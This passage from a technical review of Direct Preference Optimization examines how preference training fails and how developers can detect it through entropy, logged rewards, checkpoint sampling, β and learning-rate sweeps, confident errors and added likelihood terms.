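They also added a chosen-likelihood term to DPO at four strengths. The term had little effect on win probability when it barely changed the likelihood of chosen responses. Runs with similar likelihoods also tended to have similar win probabilities and diversity throughout training. The term therefore seems to work by controlling likelihood, and it can push likelihood too high. It helped in the refusal experiment because the likelihood of refusals had fallen so far.

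Answer length had no significant correlation with chosen likelihood for either the 7B model (-0.11, $p=0.27$) or the 35B model (0.20, $p=0.17$). Chosen likelihood therefore can't substitute for measuring length, which may still have changed during training.

### Entropy and probability mass as warning signs

If some decline in chosen likelihood helps, a developer needs to know when it has gone too far. Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the ten tokens that the model considers most likely to come next. One uses the entropy of those tokens:

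$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely token. If the ten probabilities sum to 1, $H$ ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to about 3.3, when all ten are equally likely.

The warning sign is entropy that rises and then starts to fall. At first, the model assigns the most probability to the tokens of the chosen response. As those tokens lose probability to others, the predictions become more even and entropy rises. Once the other tokens become more likely, the predictions become less even again and entropy falls. The table shows this with only two tokens.

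| | Token from the chosen response | Rival token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Peak entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Later | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Entropy is the same in the first and last rows, so its value alone can't distinguish a healthy model from a damaged one. This is a problem for Shi and colleagues' suggestion to stop training once entropy drops below a threshold, and they neither specify a threshold nor test the rule. Squeezing could also lower entropy by making the most likely token even more likely, so a reversal doesn't prove that other tokens have become more likely than the chosen response.

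The other warning sign is a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens. If it drops from 98% to 80%, plain sampling will pick a token outside the top ten about 20 times in a 100-token answer instead of twice. Shi and colleagues associate this fall with more random text and with answers that switch language partway through.

DPO and IPO produced the entropy reversal, often at about the same time as the win probability began to fall. With the hinge loss, the 7B model's entropy kept rising on UltraFeedback, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell and performance declined. That drop in probability did not recur with either model on the private dataset, or in IPO runs with a chosen-likelihood term. It therefore appeared with only one loss, one model and one dataset, while the entropy reversal appeared with two of each.

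A reversal that coincides with the decline gives no advance warning. A developer also needs two or three more measurements to distinguish it from noise, which takes another 100 or 150 updates if measurements are 50 updates apart. The first fall is not always final either, and in some 7B runs the win probability improved when entropy rose again. The main advantage of entropy is its low cost, because measuring it requires no judge.

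Later work has measured entropy without testing this alarm. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared training stages of Zephyr, an open chat model, on 200 questions, and found that DPO reduced entropy over the top ten tokens by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776. This confirms that DPO can narrow a model's predictions, but comparing finished stages can't show whether entropy reversed during training or whether a reversal is related to quality. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that in online reinforcement learning, entropy grew as training collapsed, and that suppressing the tokens predicted to raise it most made training more stable. An entropy rule for one training method may therefore fail for another.

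A more direct probe is to track the log-probability of the response that the model favored before preference training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using a favored response that was not one of the chosen responses. Its log-probability rose during DPO along with those of the chosen responses. Logging only the preference pairs would not have shown this rise.

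### What a DPO trainer logs

Hugging Face's documentation for its open-source *DPO Trainer* lists the values the software records. The table covers those most relevant to these failures.

| Logged value | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Whether the model is learning to separate the pairs | Whether its own answers are improving |
| Accuracy | How often the chosen response has the higher implicit reward | Which response the model is more likely to write |
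| Margin | How far apart the two implicit rewards are | Whether the chosen response gained or lost probability |
| Chosen and rejected rewards | How each response has moved relative to the reference | Which other responses gained probability |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | The same movement, before adjusting for the reference and $\beta$ | Which other responses gained probability |
| Entropy | How spread out predictions are on text from the dataset | How spread out they are in the model's own answers |
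| Token accuracy | How often the model's top prediction matches the chosen response | Whether a different prediction would be just as good |

The logged entropy covers the whole vocabulary, so it combines Shi and colleagues' two warning signs. It falls when probability concentrates on fewer of the top ten tokens and rises when probability shifts to tokens outside the top ten, so the two effects can cancel out. Token accuracy may be more useful because it falls when rival tokens become more likely than those of the chosen response. Shi and colleagues inferred this process from entropy, but they didn't test token accuracy as a warning sign.

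A model can reach a very low training loss and still perform poorly. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) describes DPO on medical exam questions, with random wrong options as the rejected responses. Near step 400, the loss dropped to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen2.5-7B, then rose to a plateau. The models scored 60% and 63%, 8 and 14 points below SFT. Loss on held-out pairs can also be misleading. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), higher held-out loss accompanied better win rates.

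Accuracy is easy to misread because it uses each response's probability relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of -130 and the rejected one -120, and training changes these to -131 and -126. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are -0.1 and -0.6, so the trainer counts the pair as correct. But the model is still about 150 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one.

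*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, without comparing either to the reference model. Most preference-tuned models did so for less than 60% of pairs. On AlpacaFarm, the figure for Zephyr-7B-DPO was 42%, or 54% after dividing log-probabilities by length. This stricter accuracy rose with the win rate while a model stayed near the reference model, but the two moved in opposite directions once it was further away. In the Reddit summarization experiments, the logged accuracy hardly predicted win rates.

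Software can also scale these values inconsistently. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* has a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The guide defines the margin as the difference between the rewards, which is about 0.021, ten times the logged figure. The logged loss of 0.684 also requires an average margin of at least 0.018. The code may have multiplied the margin by $\beta$ twice, since $\beta$ is 0.1 in the guide's example.

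Averages can hide the most influential pairs. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up the gradient weight of each of 1,000 pairs during GPT-2 training. The top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total at first and 40% to 44% after 1,000 passes. Few developers train for that long, but plotting chosen rewards separately for pairs with high and low CHES scores could still reveal a harmful minority.

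### Why to read chosen and rejected rewards separately

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) gives an example of a growing margin that hid a falling chosen reward. Tang used 161 preference pairs to train Qwen3.5-9B as a customer-service agent and tested 16 DPO configurations on 375 tasks. The table shows three of these configurations, with the rejected reward calculated from the other two values.

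| Configuration | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, $\beta=0.20$ | +0.03 | -2.80 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Average task score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| 150 steps, $\beta=0.20$ | -0.28 | -4.21 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, $\beta=0.15$, higher learning rate | -1.16 | -6.21 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Forgot airline and retail tasks |

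The worst of the three runs had the largest margin and the highest accuracy, and only its chosen reward indicated a problem. Tang therefore recommends a checkpoint whose chosen reward is still positive. But Tang derived this rule from the same 16 configurations used to support it, and reports no error bars. The two failed runs also trained for longer, so the negative reward may just reflect too much training.

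Training can succeed without a positive chosen reward. Training on Razin and colleagues' filtered data increased refusals even though the chosen responses became much less likely, and Shi and colleagues' best checkpoints had middling likelihoods. Reward trends also depend on the model's starting point. In *From r to Q* (2024), which used Pythia 2.8B and Reddit summaries, the chosen and rejected rewards both declined when DPO followed SFT. Without SFT, the rewards showed little clear trend and the chosen reward stayed above zero. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) treats a joint decline as harmful in itself, which is too strong given these results.

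Comparing the chosen reward with accuracy is more informative. In Tang's runs, accuracy stayed near 0.93 while the chosen reward kept falling, so the extra training lowered the probability of correct actions without much improving how the model ranked the pairs. A developer who sees this pattern has good reason to test the model's answers before continuing.

A declining margin can be a useful signal when training keeps generating new pairs. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes an on-policy DPO run in which both rewards rose and the margin widened before dropping sharply. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the largest margin. The same rule would have selected the worst of Tang's three runs, because on a fixed dataset the margin can keep growing while the model gets worse.

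### Sampling from checkpoints

The most direct way to detect these failures is to save checkpoints during training and have each one answer the same prompts. The prompts should be absent from the training data, and some should also differ from it in topic or format. They should include ordinary requests, harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (which XSTest or OR-Bench can supply), and problems with known answers. The reference model should answer all the prompts first to provide a baseline.

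| Measurement | How to count it | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Average tokens per answer and the share that reach the limit | Answers that are too long or too short |
| Repetition | Repeated four-grams in the whole answer and in its last part | Loops |
| Refusals | Full and partial refusals, with harmful and harmless prompts separate | Lost refusals or over-refusal |
| Task accuracy | Share of problems with the right answer | Forgetting or displaced correct answers |
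| KL divergence | Average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the sampled answers | Drift that the offline loss doesn't penalize |

Win rates, like repetition rates, can be compared across checkpoints only if all of them use the same decoding settings. In *From r to Q*, a search over five candidate continuations raised the DPO models' win rates by 10% to 15%. Wider searches made answers far longer and lowered the win rates.

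Shi and colleagues measured quality every 50 updates, and *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes choosing among DPO checkpoints at the same interval by their accuracy on development tasks. But the refusal training that made two models comply lasted only about a dozen updates, so checking every 50 would have missed the whole run. Ten or more checkpoints per run, with extra ones early on, would be a sensible default. Automatic counts of length and repetition take little enough compute to run at every checkpoint, and a developer can reserve more demanding tests, such as long agent tasks, for a few promising ones.

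The number of prompts determines how small a change a developer can detect. With 200 prompts, a failure rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. This sample is large enough to detect Llama's jump in repetition in the text-reconstruction experiment, but not a 2-point rise in refusals. Reusing the same prompts throughout training helps because the developer can count the ones on which the model's behavior changed. The final evaluation needs new prompts because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

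Sampling several answers per prompt can reveal a narrowing of the model's outputs that a single answer would miss. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a large model, warns that training can improve the average answer while making rare, better answers harder to sample, which would give later reinforcement learning less to build on. The model's developers therefore compared checkpoints at several sampling budgets on tasks excluded from DPO. The final DPO checkpoint scored higher at every budget.

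### Practitioners' rules of thumb

Practical guides often give numerical thresholds based on experience. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, advises developers to investigate if average answer length changes by more than 30% from the SFT model, or if the variance of answer length changes by more than 50%. In Liu and colleagues' length experiments, the 30% rule would have flagged DPO on the Llama-3 base model (a 41% increase) but not on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (21%), although length-controlled win rates rose in both cases. It is reasonable to read some answers when the threshold is crossed, but no experiment shows that quality drops at 30%.

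The same guide says that chosen rewards should be high and that accuracy should approach 1. Tang's results support watching the chosen reward but not aiming for the highest accuracy. The guide's emphasis on KL divergence has better support, because in several experiments quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from its reference. However, the guide's sample code triggers a warning at a KL divergence of 0.5, and no single threshold can suit every task because the KL divergence of a whole answer tends to grow with its length.

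Thinking Machines warns in its guide that a sharp mismatch between the starting model and the preference data will produce strange behavior, and recommends a light SFT stage or on-policy pairs. Tang, Guo and colleagues similarly found that offline training worked best when the SFT model had written at least one response in each pair. But Thinking Machines doesn't specify how large a mismatch is acceptable.

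### Models that stop acknowledging their errors

Preference training can also make a model less likely to recognize its own mistakes. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, had Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct solve school math problems from GSM8K and then judge whether each of its answers was right. They used DPO to train one version to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts on a proposed answer. Both runs used $\beta=0.1$ and lasted about 119 steps.

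The paper reports percentages, which correspond to the counts in the table.

| Training | Problems solved | Own errors flagged | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

In both runs, the loss fell close to zero, the margin grew steadily, and task accuracy rose, so none of these metrics showed the drop in flagged errors. That drop was a little over two standard errors in each run. It is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the evidence comes from one model and one kind of problem.

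Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference optimization makes models more confident in their outputs. Consistent with this, both trained models flagged fewer answers of every kind. The model trained on verdicts became more reluctant to flag answers but not clearly worse at telling right from wrong, since 68% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 51% before training. After training on solutions, only 40% of the flagged answers were wrong, so that model's judgment seems to have deteriorated as well. Alternatively, it may have learned to solve the easier problems, so that its remaining errors were harder to spot.

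A test of whether a checkpoint acknowledges its errors should count both missed errors and false alarms. A model that flagged every answer as wrong would acknowledge all its errors, but its flags wouldn't distinguish them from correct answers. The test also needs many more problems than errors. At 85% accuracy, collecting 200 errors takes about 1,300 problems, roughly the whole GSM8K test set.

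## Whether changing the learning rate and regularization strength prevents failure

When a training run fails, an obvious response is to retrain with a different learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, or a different regularization strength $\beta$. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied both on five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

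Each model went through the same SFT stage and then one pass of DPO over about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the dataset behind Olmo 3. The researchers trained every model with the same nine combinations of learning rate ($1 \times 10^{-6}$, $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and $4 \times 10^{-6}$) and $\beta$ (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They then added settings that looked promising for a particular model size, bringing the total to 10 to 18 per model. They scored the results on four chat benchmarks, in which an AI judge compares answers, and seven benchmarks with fixed scoring rules, such as school math and science questions.

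At 4B, the best and worst settings produced models about 295 Elo points apart. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one model beats the other, and a gap of 295 means the best model would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT checkpoint, while the worst settings left the model below it. If the 176-point gain came from the best settings, the worst settings lost about 119 points, and the SFT model would beat the worst model about two times out of three.

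The choice of settings can therefore determine whether DPO improves or harms a model. But Mahadik and colleagues measured overall quality and did not track loops, refusals of harmless requests or answer lengths. They also used only one random seed for each setting, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

### What β does to an update

The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap, which is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training minus the change in the rejected response's. A smaller $\beta$ therefore requires a larger gap to reach the same margin. In the table, the gradient factor is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, and the last column shows the share of the factor's starting value that remains once the gap reaches 40.

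| $\beta$ | Gap needed for a margin of 4 | Gradient factor at the start | Share remaining at a gap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.05 | 3.6% |
| 0.02 | 200 | 0.01 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.005 | 80% |
| 0.002 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 96% |

A pair with a gap of 40 has almost stopped influencing the model at $\beta=0.1$ but still has nearly all its influence at $\beta=0.002$. If the rejected response has 300 tokens and the chosen response's probability doesn't change, then to reach a margin of 4, a typical rejected token must become about 12% less likely at $\beta=0.1$, but nearly 800 times less likely at $\beta=0.002$.

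A small $\beta$ also makes the gradient smaller (third column), but this offers little protection early in training with AdamW, the optimizer used in most language-model training, including the Qwen3 runs. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running average of its recent gradient size, so a constant factor such as $\beta$ mostly cancels. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 would shrink the first update tenfold under plain gradient descent, but under AdamW the first updates stay about the same size. The main difference is how long each pair continues to affect the weights.

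With AdamW, the learning rate largely sets the size of the steps, and $\beta$ sets how far the model must move before the loss on the preference pairs levels off. A small $\beta$ may do no harm if the learning rate is too low for the model to move far in the available updates, but with a high learning rate the model can move very far. A sweep over one setting with the other held fixed can therefore be misleading.

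### Validation loss as a guide to settings

In much of machine learning, the standard way to choose settings is to pick the run with the lowest loss on held-out data. To test this for DPO, Mahadik and colleagues put the benchmarks on a common scale and averaged them into a score $Z$ for each setting. They then calculated the regret of choosing setting $i$:

$$\text{Regret}_i=\frac{\max_j Z_j-Z_i}{\max_j Z_j-\min_j Z_j}$$

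The best setting tested has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. If the best setting scores 1.2, the worst -1.3 and the chosen one -0.05, the chosen setting's regret is 0.5. Because the scale is relative, a regret of 1 can mean that the model is ruined or that it is only slightly worse than several good ones.

Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the fixed tests, 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.53 across all eleven tests. At 0.6B, this method picked the worst setting for chat.

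One reason is that the loss depends directly on $\beta$. A pair with a gap of 40 has a loss of 0.018 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.51 at $\beta=0.01$, even if the models trained at those two values give every response the same probability. So when losses differ across values of $\beta$, part of the difference comes from the loss formula itself.

Even with $\beta$ held fixed, lower loss doesn't reliably predict better benchmark scores. When the researchers compared only the learning rates within each $\beta$, the rank correlation between the two ranged from -0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. (A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings agree completely, and -1 means one reverses the other.) Ranking accuracy on the training pairs, which a DPO trainer logs, was no more reliable. Its correlations with benchmark scores were 0.95 and 1.00 for the two smallest models, but -0.23, -0.40 and 0.11 for the three larger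 ones.

The same researchers got less negative results in an earlier search, in which an algorithm tried 20 settings per model to find the lowest validation loss. The selected models had an average regret of 0.16 on the fixed tests and 0.39 on the chat tests. These figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones, because the models had a different SFT stage and the search covered a wider range of settings. Validation loss may help avoid damage to factual and reasoning ability in some setups, but it is a poor guide to the quality of a model's conversation.

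### Settings that don't carry over

The best settings for a small model did not always work well on a larger one. Among the nine shared settings, the same one was best for the 0.6B and 1.7B models. At 4B, that setting had a regret of 0.997, which made it practically the worst choice. Its regret was only 0.29 at 8B, so closeness in size didn't predict success either. The preferred learning rate rose between the two smallest models, then generally fell with size.

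Changing the preference data caused equally large reversals. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine-setting grid on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The table gives learning rates in millionths.

| Model size | Best on Dolci (learning rate, $\beta$) | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret of Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
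| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst on the other. Run length may explain part of this. One pass over UltraFeedback takes about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for Dolci, so a higher learning rate may have made up for the shorter run. Even so, developers who change datasets usually change the run length too, so the best setting may not carry over. Many of the best settings were also at the edge of the grid. The best $\beta$ on Dolci was always the lowest of the three tested, so an even lower value might have been better.

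The best settings also depend on the benchmark. At 8B, a learning rate of 4e-7 worked best on the chat tests, while 4e-6 worked best on the fixed tests. The same settings tended to do well across the four chat tests. Good settings often differed among the fixed tests, as one would expect because they cover such different abilities.

That agreement could partly reflect scoring that favors long answers. Of the four chat tests, only AlpacaEval 2 used a length-controlled score, and smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers in Park and colleagues' experiments. In another grid of settings on Llama-3.1-8B, scores on the other three chat tests were closely correlated (0.87 to 0.95), but AlpacaEval 2 tended to rank the settings in the opposite order (-0.17 to -0.42). Mahadik and colleagues suspect that the cause is its judging format, in which the judge gives a one-token verdict. The length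 correction could also be the cause, although AlpacaEval 2 results were consistent with the other tests on two smaller Llama models. Reporting answer lengths for each setting would help settle the question.

### Very small β and the push on rejected responses

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, tested much lower values of $\beta$. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 SFT model for one pass over 209,000 of the Dolci pairs, with seven values of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.002 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They measured the average score on eleven tests of math, reasoning, coding and general knowledge. Ordinary DPO scored highest at around $\beta=0.02$. Its score fell sharply at lower values, and at 0.002 it lost almost all its performance.

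Their remedy changes how strongly DPO penalizes each token of the rejected response. A rejected solution may contain correct formulas and sensible formatting along with one wrong number, but DPO penalizes all of it. Before training, their method computes the gradient $g_t$ of each rejected token's log-probability and takes its inner product with the gradient of the paired chosen response. It does the same with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two inner products is the token's score $s_t$, which determines its weight:

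$$w_t=\sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big)$$

A token with a high score gets a low weight, because penalizing it would also lower the probability of the chosen response or others like it. This targets the coupling between the gradients of chosen and rejected responses, the main mechanism behind likelihood displacement. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is a sum over the rejected tokens, and the method gives less weight to the tokens that contribute most to it.

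With these weights, performance kept improving as $\beta$ fell and was highest at 0.002. But the formula also weakens the penalty on every rejected token, because the ratio inside the sigmoid lies between -1 and 1, which keeps the weights between 0.27 and 0.73. Ordinary DPO gives each token a weight of 1. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore ran two controls at $\beta=0.002$. One gave every rejected token the average weight of 0.489, and the other drew weights at random.

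| Test | SFT model | Gradient-based weights | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.7 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 44.4 | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.8 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 68.8 | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| Average of all eleven | 39.9 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

Uniform weights prevented most of the collapse, so reducing the weight on rejected responses alone accounts for much of the benefit. This control uses the same loss as DPO-Shift with $f=0.489$.

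The choice of tokens mattered most for code. With uniform or random weights, the model scored lower on HumanEval+ than it had before DPO, while with the gradient-based weights it scored higher. A rejected program often shares most of its lines with the chosen one, and if training makes the model worse at even one piece of syntax, its programs can fail.

These results also count against treating a large $\beta$ as the safe choice. At $\beta=0.1$, the gradient-based method averaged 42.0, nearly 6 points lower than at 0.002. Keeping the model near the reference avoided the collapse but lost most of the possible gain. In the paper's headline comparison, the method beats DPO by about 1 point at $\beta=0.1$, but this result is less informative because the learning rate was $1\times10^{-5}$ for the new method and $2\times10^{-6}$ for DPO. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with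 40 for a training run, though a developer can reuse them for every run on the same dataset.

The collapsed models might have repeated text, stopped early or written fluent nonsense, and benchmark averages can't distinguish between these failures. The weighting clearly preserved ability at a small $\beta$, but its effects on refusals and answer length are unknown.

### Confident errors

Some failures increase well before benchmark scores collapse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors, which are wrong answers the model gives with an average probability of at least 95% per token. These errors are a particular problem for systems that send uncertain answers to a person for checking, because the errors don't look uncertain.

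The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one pass over 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs and asked it 22,267 factual questions.

| | Confident errors | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.20$ | 1,595 | 47.4% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.10$ | 1,630 | 47.2% |
| DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | 1,701 | 46.8% |

A larger $\beta$ reduced confident errors, as expected if these errors increase with distance from the reference model, but the effect was small. Quadrupling $\beta$ removed 106 of 1,701 errors, and even the best run made only 20 fewer than the starting model, too small a difference to count as an improvement. Switching from UltraFeedback to Anthropic-HH at $\beta=0.10$ raised the count to 1,718, so the choice of data mattered about as much as varying $\beta$ across the whole range tested.

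Most of the confident errors also predate DPO. Mistral's base model, before any instruction tuning, made fewer than 100 on the same questions. A well-chosen $\beta$ can keep DPO from adding many more, but it can't remove those the model already makes.

### Why the sweeps disagree

The three studies recommend different values of $\beta$, each for a defensible reason.

| Study | Learning rate (millionths) | Values of $\beta$ | Updates | Best $\beta$ for ordinary DPO |
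|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadik and colleagues | 0.08 to 8 | 0.01 to 0.08 | about 2,030 | 0.01 on Dolci, by the average of all benchmarks |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | 10 | 0.002 to 0.2 | about 1,630 | 0.02, by the average of all benchmarks |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 187 | 0.20, by confident errors |

The first two studies used nearly the same data, so the difference between their results probably comes from the learning rate. For the 8B model, the best learning rate in the Qwen3 grid was $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the value in the Olmo experiment. At that rate, the model may not have changed enough for $\beta=0.01$ to do damage. The Qwen3 grid also stopped at $\beta=0.01$, so it did not include the settings at which the Olmo model collapsed. Because the models and benchmarks differed too, confirming this explanation would require a grid that covers both ranges on one model.

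The third study differs mainly in what it measured. Moving a model away from the reference can improve its answers, so scores for answer quality rise with some movement. It can also make the model more certain of its mistakes, so the number of confident errors mostly rises too.

In some tasks the settings hardly matter. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Raising the regularization strength $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The model had only two labels to choose from, so any probability taken from the wrong label went to the right one. Their stated loss also omits the reference model, and they ran each setting only once, so the result is weak evidence about DPO on ordinary text.

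Raising $\beta$ has reduced growth in response length, confident errors, and the decline in summary quality during long training. The evidence that it prevents other failures is weaker. The refusal training that made two models comply and the rounds of DPO that made text-reconstruction models loop both used $\beta=0.1$, a common value, and neither experiment shows whether a larger $\beta$ would have helped. The evidence on lower learning rates concerns overall benchmark scores, and little of it connects them with any particular failure.

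### Early stopping and fewer passes

Stopping training sooner also limits how far a model moves from its reference. Huang and colleagues continued training Mistral for ten passes over the same 3,000 pairs, comparing ordinary DPO with a version that caps each pair's margin.

| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
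| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 1,612 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 45.8% | 1,610 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

Repeated passes did far more damage than any value of $\beta$ in the one-pass sweep. By the eighth pass, ordinary DPO had added nearly 800 confident errors. The count then fell while accuracy kept dropping, so a developer tracking only confident errors might have thought that the model was recovering. (The paper's figures for the same setting vary slightly between tables, with one-pass accuracy at 47.1%, 47.2% or 47.6%, but the trend over ten passes is much larger than that.)

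The cap works like early stopping for each pair. Once a pair's margin reaches the cap, its gradient becomes zero, as in SLiC's hinge loss, and the pair stops changing the model. The cap is lower when the reference model is uncertain how to begin its answer, on the theory that training on such pairs is more likely to lead the model to make unsupported claims. Ten capped passes gave fewer confident errors than stopping after one ordinary pass, with the same accuracy, though 1,480 confident errors remained.

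The Reddit summarization experiments also support shorter training, since weakly regularized models often peaked early in the first pass through the data. They support target margins too, because IPO, which uses one, declined less than DPO.

Knowing when to stop training is harder. Validation loss is unreliable, but benchmark scores from early checkpoints can at least identify poor settings. In the Qwen3 grids, the ranking of settings after 600 updates, about 30% of the run, correlated with the final ranking as follows.

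| Preference data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci, all benchmarks | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| UltraFeedback, chat tests at about 30% of the run | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

At 4B, the setting that led after 600 updates on Dolci also finished first, so a short trial on the target model was much more useful than reusing the 1.7B model's setting, which finished almost last. But the rankings could shift abruptly. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation rose from 0.08 at update 96 to 0.72 at update 144. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using early scores to narrow the candidates and don't propose a stopping rule.

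The early checkpoints also came from full-length runs, in which the learning rate declines gradually until the end. A run planned to last only 30% as long would lower its learning rate much sooner and might rank the settings differently. Copying the method therefore means starting each candidate on the full schedule and stopping the weak ones early. Automated search can help choose the candidates, but only with enough compute. In simulations based on these grids, none of four adaptive search methods beat random choice when the budget allowed about two full runs.

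Early stopping has reduced confident errors and the decline in quality from long training. It helps less with failures that begin immediately, such as the loss of refusals within about a dozen updates or the early growth in response length in Park and colleagues' runs. Stopping early could even preserve a temporary fault, such as the brief reversals in the one-word experiments.

### Adding a chosen-likelihood term

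Limiting movement doesn't tell the model which responses should keep their probability. A chosen-likelihood term does this for one response in each pair, by adding an SFT loss to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the term, and dividing by $|y_w|$, the number of tokens in the chosen response, keeps long responses from dominating. Some versions use the sum without dividing it. Dutulescu and colleagues list *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) among the methods that add such a term to counter the fall in chosen likelihood. Meta used such a term to train Llama 3. The term always pushes the chosen response's probability up, whereas DPOP's penalty applies only when that probability drops below its reference value.

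The DPO loss was 0.018 in both endings from the first section, where the chosen response's log-probability went from -120 to either -130 or -110. Adding the chosen response's per-token negative log-likelihood with weight $\lambda=1$ makes the total losses 1.318 and 1.118 for a 100-token response, so training now favors the ending in which the chosen response's log-probability rose.

The right strength $\lambda$ depends on $\beta$. The preference loss weights the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, while the added term weights it by a constant $\lambda/|y_w|$, or 0.01 in this example. At the start of training, that constant is a fifth of the preference loss's weight when $\beta=0.1$ and twice its weight when $\beta=0.01$. AdamW doesn't remove this difference, because it rescales the combined gradient rather than each term separately.

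The earlier example of coupled gradients, with $\|g_w\|^2=4$ and $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle=5$, shows what this can mean. Per unit of learning rate, one small step of plain gradient descent changes the chosen log-probability by

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(4-5)+\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\times 4$$

This is -0.01 at $\beta=0.1$, so the chosen response still loses probability, and +0.035 at $\beta=0.01$, where it gains. The balance also shifts during training. Once a pair's margin reaches 4 at $\beta=0.1$, the added term pushes more than five times as hard as the preference loss, so training on that pair is mostly SFT. Changing $\beta$ without adjusting $\lambda$ therefore also changes the balance between the two terms.

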